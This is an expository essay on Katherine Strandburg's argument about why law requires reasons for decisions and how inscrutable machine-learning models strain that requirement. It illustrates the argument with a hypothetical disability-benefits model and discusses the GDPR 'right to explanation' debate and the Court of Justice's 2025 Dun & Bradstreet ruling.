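# Katherine Strandburg on the value of explanation for machine-learning decisions

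## The 2016 talk and the legal duty to give reasons

Courts, benefit offices, lenders and employers make many decisions with the help of machine-learning models, computer programs that predict something about a person from records of other people. An official who decides without a model usually owes the person affected, the decision subject, some account of the reasons. When a model is used, even the people who built it often struggle to explain how it produced its prediction. Lawyers and computer scientists have debated the consequences for well over a decade.

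Katherine Strandburg, a law professor at New York University (NYU) and faculty director of its Information Law Institute, asks what the law gains by requiring explanations before asking whether a model can be made to explain its output. Strandburg's background is unusual for a lawyer. *Katherine Strandburg*, a biography on the website of the American privacy group EPIC, lists a doctorate from Cornell and a physics research post at Argonne National Laboratory, both before law school.

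The argument first appears in Strandburg's *Decisionmaking, Machine Learning and the Value of Explanation*, a talk she gave in Venice on December 16, 2016, at *The Human Use of Machine Learning*, a one-day IEEE SMC Society workshop for engineers, philosophers and lawyers. Her 20 slides survive, and the workshop's program also links to an abstract and a video, but no full paper under that title seems to have followed. The slides are mostly bullet points of a line or two, and some steps of the argument are left unstated. On one slide, Strandburg apologizes that her legal references are "quite US-centric" but says the underlying principles are general.

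Strandburg returned to the subject in April 2017, on a panel about the reasons for requiring reasons at NYU School of Law's *Algorithms and Explanations* (2017), a two-day conference held by the Information Law Institute. Strandburg's fullest statement is a Columbia Law Review essay, *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), which covers the people who write the criteria for decisions. A companion chapter, *Adjudicating with Inscrutable Decision Rules* (2021), covers the people who apply those criteria to cases. The premise is still disputed. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, counts the need for explanation among the strongest arguments for keeping human decision-makers, but then offers a reason to doubt it.

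### Features, outcomes and inscrutable models

The slides contain almost nothing on how machine learning works, presumably because much of the audience already knew, but Strandburg explains it in the 2019 essay. A developer starts with records of past cases. Each record contains features, the input data that the model will use, such as a defendant's age, the charge and the number of earlier arrests. It also contains an outcome variable, which the model is to predict, such as whether police arrested the defendant again before trial. In training, a computer searches for a mathematical function that takes in the features and returns something close to the recorded outcome in as many of the past cases as possible. Developers usually set some cases aside to check the result. Officials can then enter a new defendant's features and get a prediction.

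The outcome variable is often a stand-in for what the decision maker wants to know. A judge deciding on pretrial release wants to know how likely the defendant is to commit a serious crime if freed, but the available data may record only arrests for any crime, which Strandburg calls a loose and biased proxy. Developers often have to rely on data collected for another purpose. The data leave out facts that are rare or hard to record for thousands of people at once. A model's generalizability is how well it handles cases unlike those it was built from. No calculation can measure this in advance, because it depends on cases nobody has seen yet.

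None of this necessarily makes a model hard to follow. With two features, the function might add two points for each earlier arrest and subtract one for every ten years of age, and anyone could check the sum. Checking becomes hopeless in practice when there are several hundred features and the effect of each depends on the values of the others. Deep learning passes the data through many layers of small calculations, and according to Strandburg, nobody can write the resulting function in a standard form such as a closed equation or a decision tree.

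Strandburg takes her definition of "inscrutable" from Selbst and Barocas (2018), *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. A decision is inscrutable when the rules behind it are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". This is different from secrecy, because a company can keep a two-line formula secret or publish every number in a model that remains inscrutable. Developers accept inscrutability because a more complicated function can always fit the training data more closely.

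### Who owes reasons

Strandburg begins the talk with procedural due process, the US constitutional requirement of fair procedure before government takes away life, liberty or property. How much procedure that means varies from case to case. The slides paraphrase, without naming it, the test that the Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits that the government had stopped without first holding a hearing. A court weighs three factors:

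1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of any additional safeguard;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the additional safeguard would cost.

A written statement of reasons is one such safeguard. Read strictly, the test would require one only if the wrong decisions it prevented outweighed the burden of providing it. Strandburg nevertheless calls explanation "a core aspect of due process" on the slides. In the more carefully worded 2019 essay, Strandburg describes reason-giving as the least common denominator of due process requirements, but grants that government decision-makers do not always have to give reasons.

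On its face, the test covers the size of the stake, the likelihood of error and the cost. Strandburg then gives explanation five purposes, and one of them, respect for the dignity of the person affected, is hard to fit under any of those three factors. The slides don't address this tension. If a model made fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced, the case for requiring reasons would be weaker under the test, but the case based on dignity would not change.

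The slides list those who must explain their decisions as judges, who generally give reasons in writing or aloud; agencies that make rules, which must respond to comments on their proposals; and agency adjudicators, who decide individual cases inside an agency and must give reasons so that a court can review the decision. The essay adds that agencies usually make rules through "notice and comment". An agency publishes a proposed rule with its data and reasoning, takes comments from the public, and issues the final rule with a statement that answers the major criticisms and explains why it rejected the alternatives. Because judges often lack the expertise to say whether the rule is a good one, they take a "hard look" at the record to see whether the agency reasoned its way from evidence to the rule or left out something important. An agency that later changes the rule must also explain the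 change.

One part of that account is out of date. When Strandburg wrote, courts generally had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024. The agencies' duty to give reasons did not depend on it.

Some decision-makers need not explain their decisions, and Strandburg gives a different reason for each. Juries are exempt because they consist of the parties' "peers". Legislatures are exempt because they have democratic legitimacy, since voters chose their members and can remove them. Government also need not explain actions that have no significant impact, or when it has a good reason not to, as in investigations. If a tax office published how it picks returns for audit, evaders would learn what to avoid. Cofone and Strandburg later took up this problem in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019), where they discuss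 when investigators should disclose the proxies they use and when they should keep them secret.

The slides do not apply these grounds to a model. A model is not a peer or an elected body, so the exemptions for juries and legislatures do not carry over, unless perhaps a legislature wrote the model into a statute. The ground for investigations does carry over, because the danger of tipping off the target is the same whether an inspector or a program selects the tax return. Strandburg's essay lists tax auditing as one use of automated tools.

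### Describing a decision and justifying it

Early in the talk, Strandburg distinguishes two senses of "explanation": a descriptive explanation of how a decision-maker reached an outcome, and a justification of why that outcome is the right one.

Suppose a benefits scheme pays people who are "unable to work", and an official turns down a warehouse worker with a damaged back. The official might explain that the medical report shows the claimant can sit at a desk for six hours, and that "unable to work" means unable to do any job, not only the old one. Since desk jobs exist, the claim fails. Strandburg lists three ways to challenge such an explanation. The facts may be wrong, for example because the report belongs to another patient. The legal analysis may contain a logical mistake. Or the explanation may not be credible, for example because the official refuses nearly everyone and pastes in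 the same paragraph each time.

To justify the decision, the official would have to argue that it is right, for instance because the scheme is meant to insure people against incapacity, not against the loss of a particular trade. A critic can reject the values behind that argument or find it unpersuasive. Evidence will settle many disputes over description, but not whether the state ought to expect a 58-year-old warehouse worker to retrain as a clerk.

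Nobody can check a descriptive explanation against the official's actual thinking. Defenders of opaque models often point this out, and add that human beings are black boxes too. In the 2019 essay, Strandburg replies that this "misses the mark". The law requires reasons precisely because people are inscrutable and prone to bias and error, she argues, and it never relied on a faithful report of their thinking. The reply is a good one, but it brings descriptive explanation close to justification. If a judge's opinion need not be a true record of how the judge reached the decision, most of its value must lie in whether the stated reasons hold up. The 2016 slides give description a more independent role.

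With a model, by contrast, a developer can print out every number and every step of the calculation, and a claimant who followed it all would still not learn why the refusal was right. Selbst and Barocas make a related point when they distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. People may be able to read a nonintuitive model and still see no sense in what it relies on. For example, a rule that marked down everyone who applied on a Monday would be easy to describe but would seem to make no sense.

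### Interpreting the law and applying it

Strandburg then uses the distinction to divide legal decision-making into interpretation and application. Interpreting a law is almost never entirely straightforward and usually involves values, so the interpreter owes both a descriptive explanation and a justification. Applying an already interpreted law to a particular case means finding the facts and deriving a decision from them. A descriptive explanation is enough for this, according to the slide.

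The slide gives no reason for this. Presumably, the reasoning is that value judgments are made when the official interprets the rule. Once the official has defended "any job" as the right meaning and established that the claimant can do desk work, the refusal follows. If someone asks why the refusal is right, the answer is the defense of that interpretation. This matters a good deal for automation, because computers are best at applying settled rules to settled facts. If applying a rule never needs a justification, a machine could take over that step with little loss of reasons.

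The claim holds for some laws. One of the essay's examples is drunk driving. Many US states require a finding of intoxication above a fixed blood-alcohol level, so a sound test result over the limit leaves nothing to justify. Below that level, the same laws require someone to judge whether the driver was intoxicated, which means deciding how much slurred speech or weaving across lanes is enough.

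"Unable to work" is harder to apply. Suppose everyone agrees that the phrase means unable to hold any regular job, and that the claimant can manage desk work on most days but, on two or three days a month, without warning, is in too much pain to get out of bed. The official must still decide how many missed days make a job impossible to hold, and how much pain the state may ask someone to put up with at a desk. The agreed definition doesn't settle either question, so the official has to make a choice about values that the claimant could fairly ask to hear defended. Even finding the facts involves interpretation, because whether someone "can sit for six hours" depends on what counts as being able to.

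Strandburg could answer that the official has gone back to interpreting, has in effect added a sub-rule about absences, and owes a justification for it. That answer preserves the claim but makes it nearly true by definition, since any value judgment made during application now counts as interpretation. It also means that interpretation can continue after cases start to arrive. Strandburg's later essay suggests the same. It places decision criteria on a range from rule-like to standard-like. Standard-like criteria leave adjudicators to decide which facts matter and how much, and adjudicators use "normative judgment", among other things, where rules deal badly with a case.

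Whoever builds a model has to settle the question of missed days before the hearing, because automated assessment is "utterly rule-like", as Strandburg puts it in the essay. The builder may do so without noticing, through the choice of outcome variable. A model trained on whether past claimants won their benefits will predict what officials used to decide, including their mistakes. A model trained on whether claimants had a job a year later will predict something that depends on the local labor market and employers' prejudices as well as health. Neither outcome is the same as being unable to work. Choosing between them is an act of interpretation, even if an outside contractor makes the choice and regards it as a technical setting, and by the standard of the 2016 slides the person who makes it owes a justification.

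## Five purposes of explanation, and what automation does to each

On the slides, Strandburg gives five reasons for requiring explanations: they make decisions more accurate, make them fairer, build legitimacy and trust in institutions, help people comply with the law, and respect people's dignity and autonomy. She goes through the list first for human decision-makers and then for automated ones.

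One invented case can illustrate all five purposes. Suppose the benefits office that turned down the warehouse worker starts using a model. Its developer trained it on ten years of old files to predict whether an official would have granted the claim. One feature is the number of appointments the claimant missed in the past year. Officials used to close the file of anyone who kept missing appointments, so the model gives such people a low score. The worker missed four, each on a morning when the pain was too bad to get out of bed, and the office refuses the claim. Those absences were probably the best evidence of incapacity in the file, but they lowered the worker's score.

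### Accuracy and the chance to contest

Strandburg uses "accuracy" more broadly than computer scientists usually do. They call a model accurate when its predictions match the recorded outcomes. On the slides, a decision is accurate when the decision-maker reads the law correctly, weighing values where the text leaves room for them, and applies that reading soundly to true and relevant facts. The benefits model could match 95 percent of the old files and still be inaccurate in Strandburg's sense, because the old officials were wrong about missed appointments.

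Explaining should help in several ways. An official who has to write down the reasons for a refusal may notice that they don't hold up. Strandburg calls this the "show your work" phenomenon in the 2019 essay, after the way schools teach mathematics. An official who expects others to read the reasons will also take more care. Written reasons give the claimant something to dispute and a higher authority something to review. Finally, explanations can reveal patterns when read together. Someone who read fifty refusals that all cited missed appointments might ask why so many people in pain were missing them.

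The slides therefore list contesting a decision under accuracy, as one way explanations correct mistakes, and not as a separate purpose. On that view, if appeals against a very good model almost never succeeded, there would be little reason to keep them.

People who face such systems, however, seem to value appeals for more than fixing mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two hiring systems, eight times each. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 percent), and whether the system came with an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human evaluation from the start, or an independent bias audit. An appeal made people 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and a "meaningful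 explanation" made them 12.8 points more likely. Neither effect changed much with the error rate. If people wanted appeals only to fix mistakes, an appeal should have mattered more in systems that made more of them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the result, which is that people may doubt that an appeal works in a system that is often wrong. Participants also saw only the words "meaningful explanation", not an actual explanation, and no real job was at stake. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that appeals serve only accuracy. They may also serve dignity, the last purpose on the list.

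According to Strandburg, automation improves accuracy in one respect. A program applies a settled reading of the law to a settled set of data without slips, such as counting four absences as five. But someone has to put the legal test into a form that a programmer can code, which may distort the interpretation and hide the value judgments in it. Available data also have to stand in for the facts. And without explanations, bad results may accumulate without leading to reform.

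The worry about coding the law applies more to a hand-written program than to a trained model. Nobody at the benefits office wrote a rule about missed appointments. The model learned it from the old files, so nobody had to defend it. Strandburg argues that developers can explain all their design choices, and that having to explain them would improve those choices. She doubts that developers have enough incentive, because many public bodies buy their models from outside firms under confidentiality agreements, and outsiders may never see the work.

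### Fairness

Strandburg traces unfair decisions to bad motives, unconscious bias, and rules that produce unfair results even when officials apply them correctly. Explanation affects each of these sources differently.

An official with a bad motive, such as refusing claimants because of their ethnicity, has to invent another reason, which may fit the file badly. A reviewer who finds the reason implausible may overturn the decision, and an official who foresees this may not make it in the first place. Unconscious bias can also lead to an explanation that is unconvincing, sometimes even to the person writing it. If the rules themselves are unfair, a reviewer may have to read many explanations together to see the pattern. Strandburg concedes that each of these checks may fail. The check on lying also depends on plausible false reasons being hard to write, and language models have made them much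 easier to write since 2016.

According to the slides, computers have no bad motives or implicit biases, but the people who encode the law and select the data may have both. A trained model can be biased even if its developer is fair-minded. If officials spent ten years disbelieving people with depression, a model trained on their files will score those people lower. In the essay, Strandburg cites a more hopeful argument by the law professor Anupam Chander, that even programmers who intend to discriminate are likely to avoid writing discrimination into code. That is plausible for hand-written rules but less reassuring when the discrimination comes from the training data.

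Automation lets developers build a numerical measure of fairness into the system and check decisions against it, which would be difficult for an office full of officials. But the developers first have to choose a measure. The benefits office might aim to refuse the same share of claimants with depression as of claimants with back injuries. Or it might aim to wrongly refuse the same share of the people in each group who really can't work. Closing the gap on one measure will often widen it on the other. Strandburg treats this choice as a value judgment that involves trade-offs, so whoever makes it should explain and justify it.

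Strandburg writes that without explanations "or some other form of ex post analysis", automated systems will not detect rules that have unfair results. This is a real concession, because an auditor who compared a thousand refusals with the claimants' medical records could discover the problem with missed appointments without explaining any of the refusals.

### Legitimacy, trust and certificates

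Psychologists have found that people think better of a decision process when it treats them fairly, and Strandburg expects explanations to contribute to this effect. She also warns of its "evil twin", complacency about unjust results. An office can hold such a thorough hearing that everyone accepts the unjust decision that follows. She thinks explanation is harder to abuse in this way, presumably because a written explanation shows when a decision has no good reasons behind it.

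The slides then turn to a technical alternative. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) want designers to build systems that can prove their "procedural regularity", meaning that the office decided every case under announced rules and applied them consistently. They argue that publishing the rules isn't enough, because a claimant can still wonder whether the office used them or a bureaucrat acted on a whim. Their tools come partly from cryptography. The office first publishes a commitment to its model, which hides the model from outsiders and prevents the office from swapping it. After each decision, the office publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which certifies correct execution by letting anyone check that the committed model produced this result from this claimant's data, without seeing either.

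Kroll and colleagues show how to redesign the American diversity visa lottery along these lines. The method suits a lottery well because an applicant could ask for little more than proof that officials ran the draw as announced. In a disability claim, by contrast, the certificate would show that the office scored the worker with the same model as everyone else and that no clerk altered the result, but it would be just as valid if the four absences came from another person's file.

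Strandburg accepts that such certificates would increase trust, but objects that they do not ensure that the law is read properly or that the facts are correct. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent rule may be bad policy, and that showing it to be well justified is a separate task, which Strandburg considers the main one. She warns that without explanation, trust may fall, and that a statistical correlation may not be sufficient justification. A certificate could bring back the evil twin if an impressive proof of regular procedure made people less inclined to question the rule.

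Researchers can test whether explanations make automated decisions seem fairer. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues wrote short cases in which a computer decided against someone, for example over a loan or a promotion. They used four styles of explanation: how much each input counted, what would have changed the decision, a similar past case, and statistics about people in the same demographic group. In one online study, 325 people in Britain, split into five groups, read 12 cases each, with a single style throughout or no explanation. The style mostly made little difference to how just they thought the decisions were. In another study, 65 people saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same applicant, each with a different style. This time the style mattered, and decisions explained by a similar past case seemed least just. The tests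 compared the styles with one another, so they provide little evidence about whether an explanation is better than none.

Henning and Langenbach later made that comparison the focus of a much larger experiment, reported in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* (first circulated as a working paper, Langenbach 2024). The 4,250 participants judged human and automated decisions in three public settings, including university admissions and daycare places. Giving reasons made both kinds of decision seem fairer. When the reasons were individualized enough, they helped the automated decisions more and largely closed the gap in perceived fairness.

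This is good evidence that explanations increase trust, but not that the trust is deserved. Participants rated how fair a decision seemed, and a persuasive bad reason might also have received a high rating. Binns and colleagues worry about explanations that exploit cognitive biases to inflate people's sense of justice. Testing Strandburg's belief that the evil twin has trouble with explanations would require a different experiment, in which some of the explained decisions were plainly unjust.

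### Compliance with the law

People also learn from explanations what the law requires. This helps the person affected the next time, and helps everyone else once somebody collects the explanations. Strandburg notes that this benefit assumes compliance is a good thing. She then asks whether people could also use explanations to game the system. She answers that citizens ordinarily have a right to know the law and to keep strictly to its letter, and that gaming is possible only where officials have discretion and compliance is not the goal, as when they choose whom to investigate.

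The benefits case suggests that gaming is possible more widely than that. A claimant who learns that absences count has good reason to take painkillers, attend every appointment and spend the next two days in bed. The score rises, but the claimant is no more able to work. Nor is this compliance with the law, which never mentioned appointments. People can game any feature that is only a loose proxy for the legal criterion, even when officials have no discretion.

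For automated decisions, Strandburg grants that some kinds of program require a precise statement of the rule, and that publishing it helps people comply with the encoded version. How much good that does depends on whether the encoded version is a valid reading of the law. A rule produced by machine learning may be hard to interpret, or people may understand it but not easily see how to follow it. If the effect of an absence depends on the claimant's age, postcode and two hundred other things, the claimant has no obvious way to act on the rule.

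People seem to want explanations they can act on. Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a lab, and some accepted a refusal more readily when the explanation showed a realistic way to get a different result. One complained that demographic statistics offered "no information you can do anything with".

### Dignity and autonomy

The last purpose is to show respect for the people a decision affects. Strandburg holds that this makes explanations valuable in themselves, even when they don't improve decisions. Explanations increase autonomy by giving people options about whether and how to comply, and they treat people as democratic citizens "rather than subjects". Strandburg grants that the democratic part of this argument is weaker for private firms, since a job applicant has no vote on an employer's aims.

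According to Strandburg, explanations serve this purpose for automated decisions just as they do for any others, but some versions of interpretability will not provide the kind of justification that dignity requires. A page of weights, for instance, would not give the worker a reason they could be expected to accept.

Some people think that any automated judgment of a person is degrading, and the study by Binns and colleagues takes its title from a participant who objected to one on those grounds. Strandburg does not adopt that view in the essay. She asks whether inscrutability causes a further problem where an ordinary rigid rule would have been acceptable. She answers that this depends on the stakes, the reasons for automating, and how fully the office explains what it can. She tells officials to be prepared for citizens to reject an inscrutable model for some decisions, however well it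 performs in tests.

### Three documents the claimant might receive

Suppose the office could send the worker one of three documents. The first is a letter in which an official gives the reasons for the refusal. The second is a list of the features that most influenced the score, with missed appointments at the top. The third is a certificate of the kind Kroll and colleagues propose.

| Purpose | Written reasons | List of influential features | Certificate |
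|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The worker can dispute the facts and the step from absences to fitness for work | The worker can correct the number of absences | Rules out tampering and faulty execution |
| Fairness | A reviewer can look for a pretext | May expose a suspect feature, but not why it matters | Shows that everyone faced the same model, fair or unfair |
| Legitimacy and trust | Strong if the reasons are good | Weak, since a correlation may not justify the refusal | Some, for the procedure only |
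| Compliance | Tells the worker what the law requires | Tells the worker what to change, even if the law doesn't care about it | None while the model stays sealed |
| Dignity and autonomy | Addresses the worker as someone to persuade | Informs without justifying | Offers nothing to answer |

The letter does best on every line except tampering, where the certificate gives a guarantee that no letter can. But this ranking assumes the official thought about the claim before writing. An official who sees a low score and then writes a paragraph to match it would produce a letter that looks the same.

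### Human black boxes

That possibility revives the objection that human minds are black boxes too. Strandburg answers that the law requires reasons precisely because they are, and adds that a large institution has no single mind to uncover. She made the case again in February 2023, in a contribution to a one-day meeting on AI and law at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. She treated explanation as a way to justify decisions, and asked whether other ways of validating a model might sometimes serve the same purpose.

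The reply explains why the law can require people to give reasons even though no one can see their thinking, but it doesn't follow that a model can meet the same requirement. Having to give reasons works on officials because they can respond to it. An official who can't write a convincing refusal may grant the claim. One who writes that four missed appointments show fitness for work has taken a position that the next claimant can quote back. With a trained model, a second program may print an account of the score, but the account changes neither the score nor the treatment of the next claimant. The duty to give reasons has to fall on the people who chose the old files as training data and on those who decided to rely on the result.

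Strandburg's view of reasons leaves room for an inscrutable model. If reasons need not report how a decision came about, an official could let the model flag a doubtful claim, study the file, and write reasons that don't depend on the model's score. It would then matter little that nobody understood the model. But if the official finds no such reasons and the score is still low, refusing the claim means relying on a correlation. If the official then writes a letter that presents the refusal as reasoned, the requirement to give reasons no longer imposes the discipline that made it worthwhile.

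### Understanding a rule without knowing whether it is right

Even a complete understanding of the model might not help. Selbst and Barocas argue that people who read a description of a model usually rely on intuition to judge whether its rules are justified, often without acknowledging it. Intuition works well for the rule about missed appointments, which looks wrong as soon as someone points out that pain keeps people at home. But suppose the model also marks down anyone who used three or more pharmacies in a year. That rule is nonintuitive in their sense, because it is easy to read but hard to judge. Developers value machine learning partly because it finds such patterns, which nobody would have thought to look for.

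This limits Strandburg's claim on the slides that descriptive explanations improve accuracy as well as justifications do. A description helps a reviewer catch a mistake only if the reviewer can recognize it as one. Selbst and Barocas also consider dignity and the ability to act on an explanation, two of the reasons Strandburg gives, and conclude that neither fully answers concerns about automated decisions.

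They propose looking at how developers built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. A record of careful development can sometimes justify a rule that people can't judge by intuition. In the benefits case, the record could reveal that the developer used officials' old decisions as the outcome variable because no other data were available, which would give the worker a better ground for appeal than any list of weights. The pharmacy rule is harder to justify to a claimant this way. The record might show that competent people had tested the rule and found that it held up, and that might satisfy a court reviewing the whole system. But a claimant who lost because of the rule would still not know what pharmacies have to do with being unable to work.

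## The European right to explanation, and who else needs reasons

In the European Union, someone in the worker's position might have a legal claim to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a "right to explanation", a phrase that appears in none of its articles.

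### What the GDPR provides

Articles 13 and 14 list what an organization must tell people when it starts to use their data. If it makes automated decisions about them, it must disclose this, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and expected consequences of those decisions for them. Article 15 lets people request the same information later, including after a decision has gone against them.

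Article 22 covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan. An organization may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorizes them, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, people can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must include its own safeguards. A benefits office would probably have to rely on such a law.

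Article 22 does not list an explanation among these safeguards, but Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no rights by themselves, and much of the dispute was about this difference between the article and the recital.

### Four views of the right

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the dispute in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, a short paper for a machine-learning workshop. They thought the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. At a minimum, the explanation would have to show how the input features related to the prediction, so that a rejected applicant could learn which features mattered most. Their legal argument was brief because they were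 mainly telling computer scientists what to prepare for.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi gave the opposite answer in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision, and found no binding right to the second. Article 22 does not include a right to explanation, and the omission seemed deliberate because the European Parliament had included one in an earlier draft. The information required by Articles 13 and 14 is due before any decision is made. Article 15 repeats their wording and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so Wachter and her co-authors thought it too covered only the system in general.

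In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the person who receives it can use it, for example to contest the decision. They also doubted the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who understood the system and had the applicant's data could work out why the application failed. This second argument is weak when the model is inscrutable, a problem that doesn't affect the argument from usefulness.

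In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a right to explanation, even if it existed, was probably the wrong remedy. It would apply only to a narrow class of decisions, and the explanations computer scientists can produce may not be the kind lawyers have in mind. Most people also lack the time and expertise to use an explanation, so a right to one may only give the appearance of a remedy. Edwards and Veale put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as the duty to assess the impact of risky data processing before it begins.

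### The ruling on a ten-euro phone contract

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, answered the main legal question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy.

CK asked for the logic behind the assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain sociodemographic data about her "equal weighting", and supplied a score that showed very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already met its obligation. CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her on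 each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer. The judges then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The judges reasoned that people who do not understand why a decision went against them cannot properly use their right to contest it. The ruling is close to Selbst and Powles's position. Wachter and her co-authors were right that Article 22 does not mention explanation, but the Court found the right in Article 15 and used Recital 71 to interpret it.

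An organization must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", briefly and in terms the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every computational step is sufficient, which rules out some of what the Austrian expert wanted as an explanation. The complexity of a system does not excuse its operator from this duty. In its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the organization used and how. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation.

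Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Member states cannot decide this in advance, so the Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally refused access where a trade secret was at stake.

The words "actually applied" make the European rule stricter in one respect than the American practice Strandburg describes, in which the reasons officials give need not be a true record of their thinking. CK was entitled to know how the agency had reached its result. The favorable score she received shows why this matters, because a plausible account of a calculation that nobody used would have been worse than no account.

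The right still applies only to automated decisions as defined in Article 22, but that category is broader than it may seem. In a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score is itself such a decision if the business that receives it draws strongly on it. Article 22 might therefore still apply when a benefits official signs the refusal letters but refuses nearly every claim with a low score.

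### Strandburg's objection to the debate

Strandburg did not mention the GDPR in her US-centric slides of December 2016. The European dispute had barely begun, and Wachter and her co-authors first circulated their paper later that month. At the NYU School of Law conference the following April, Strandburg was on the opening panel with Selbst, and Wachter spoke about regulation that afternoon.

By 2019 Strandburg knew the dispute well, but she did not take a side. In the essay, she writes that the GDPR "arguably" gives people a right to explanation, and she lists seven papers on the question in a footnote. She criticizes the debate for concentrating on explanations to decision subjects and neglecting everyone else who needs reasons.

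Talia Gillis and Josh Simons made a related criticism in *Explanation < Justification* (2019). As Strandburg quotes them, institutions should justify their design choices "not to individuals, but to empowered regulators" or other public bodies. In their view, an institution is accountable only if it answers to someone who can oversee it and enforce the rules. In the benefits case, the office would have to defend its use of the old files to an inspector with the power to stop it, even if the worker never complained.

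Strandburg agrees with Gillis and Simons that the public and its regulators need explanations, and says she reaches similar conclusions by a different route. But she calls public accountability "only one step" toward a realistic view. A regulator, like a claimant, is outside the organization that makes the decision, and people inside it also need reasons from one another.

### From three parties to five

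Strandburg illustrates this with two diagrams. The simple one, which she thinks underlies most of the debate, has a decision-maker in the middle. The decision-maker explains individual outcomes to decision subjects and, separately, explains the design of its tools to the public and oversight bodies.

This picture suits a small lender whose owner reads every application. A large benefits system divides the work. Agenda setters decide what the system is for. In a democracy these are ultimately the public, often acting through a legislature or the courts. Rulemakers turn the goals into criteria, and adjudicators apply the criteria to cases. Reviewing authorities, such as an appeal tribunal, check the results. Strandburg's second diagram connects these groups and the decision subjects by "explanatory flows", meaning that reasons have to pass between them. She discusses some of the links at length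 and leaves others to the diagram. In the benefits case, they might look like this:

| Link | Reasons that have to pass | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setters to rulemakers | What the system is meant to achieve | The benefit insures people against incapacity, not against losing a particular trade |
| Rulemakers to agenda setters and the public | The criteria, and why they serve the goal | Why the developer used officials' past decisions as the outcome variable |
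| Between subject experts and data scientists | What the data mean and what the tool can do with them | People in severe pain often miss appointments |
| Rulemakers to adjudicators | How to apply the criteria and when to depart from them | When an official may disregard a low score |
| Adjudicators to reviewing authorities | How the official reached the result, and on what evidence | The medical report, and the weight given to the score |
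| Adjudicators to decision subjects | Why this claim failed | A letter the worker can answer |

In this system, the letter to the worker depends on all the earlier links. If the developer never told the agency that missed appointments lowered the score, the agency could not tell the official, and the official could not tell the worker.

### Accountability and coordination

Strandburg gives two reasons why dividing up the work creates a need for explanation. One is accountability. Someone who delegates a task often cannot tell whether it was done well, and the person doing it may have different aims. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, and American law responds to it partly by requiring agents to tell their principals what the principals would want to know. Having to explain a rule to the legislature or the public makes it easier to detect when a rulemaker is biased, careless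 or too close to a vendor. It can also expose honest mistakes, such as overlooking a kind of claimant.

The other is coordination, which would be necessary even if everyone were honest and hard-working. Strandburg thinks legal scholars have paid less attention to it because ordinary rules already provide much of it. An official can read a written rule and understand roughly what it requires, and a rulemaker who prepares a public justification has to consult colleagues. If the rule is replaced by an inscrutable model, the official can no longer read what is required.

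Since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* (2005), US federal judges must calculate and consider the sentence that the federal sentencing guidelines recommend, but they may depart from it. Strandburg points out that a judge can't sensibly decide whether to depart without knowing the basis for the recommendation. The benefits official has the same problem with a low score. Telling the official to "use judgment" helps little if nobody can say whether the score already reflects the back injury.

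Data scientists make coordination even harder. They specialize in building tools rather than in disability or sentencing, and often work for an outside company. Strandburg compares them to empirical economists, who can apply their methods to many fields but build faulty models if they know too little about the field they are studying. She warns agencies not to treat the work as a job for the IT department, since a data scientist's choices about data and outcomes directly affect who gets the benefit.

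### Does the worker still need a right?

Strandburg presents her account as an addition to the debate. Decision subjects are still in the second diagram, and she calls explanation to the designers of a system "equally important". But her account could also be used to argue against an individual right to explanation. Most of the choices that doomed the worker's claim were made before it arrived, and other people were better placed to question them. A regulator might have spotted the problem with the old files in an afternoon, while thousands of claimants, each with only one letter, might never have noticed it. A reader persuaded by Edwards and Veale could conclude that the money spent on letters would do more good if spent on inspectors.

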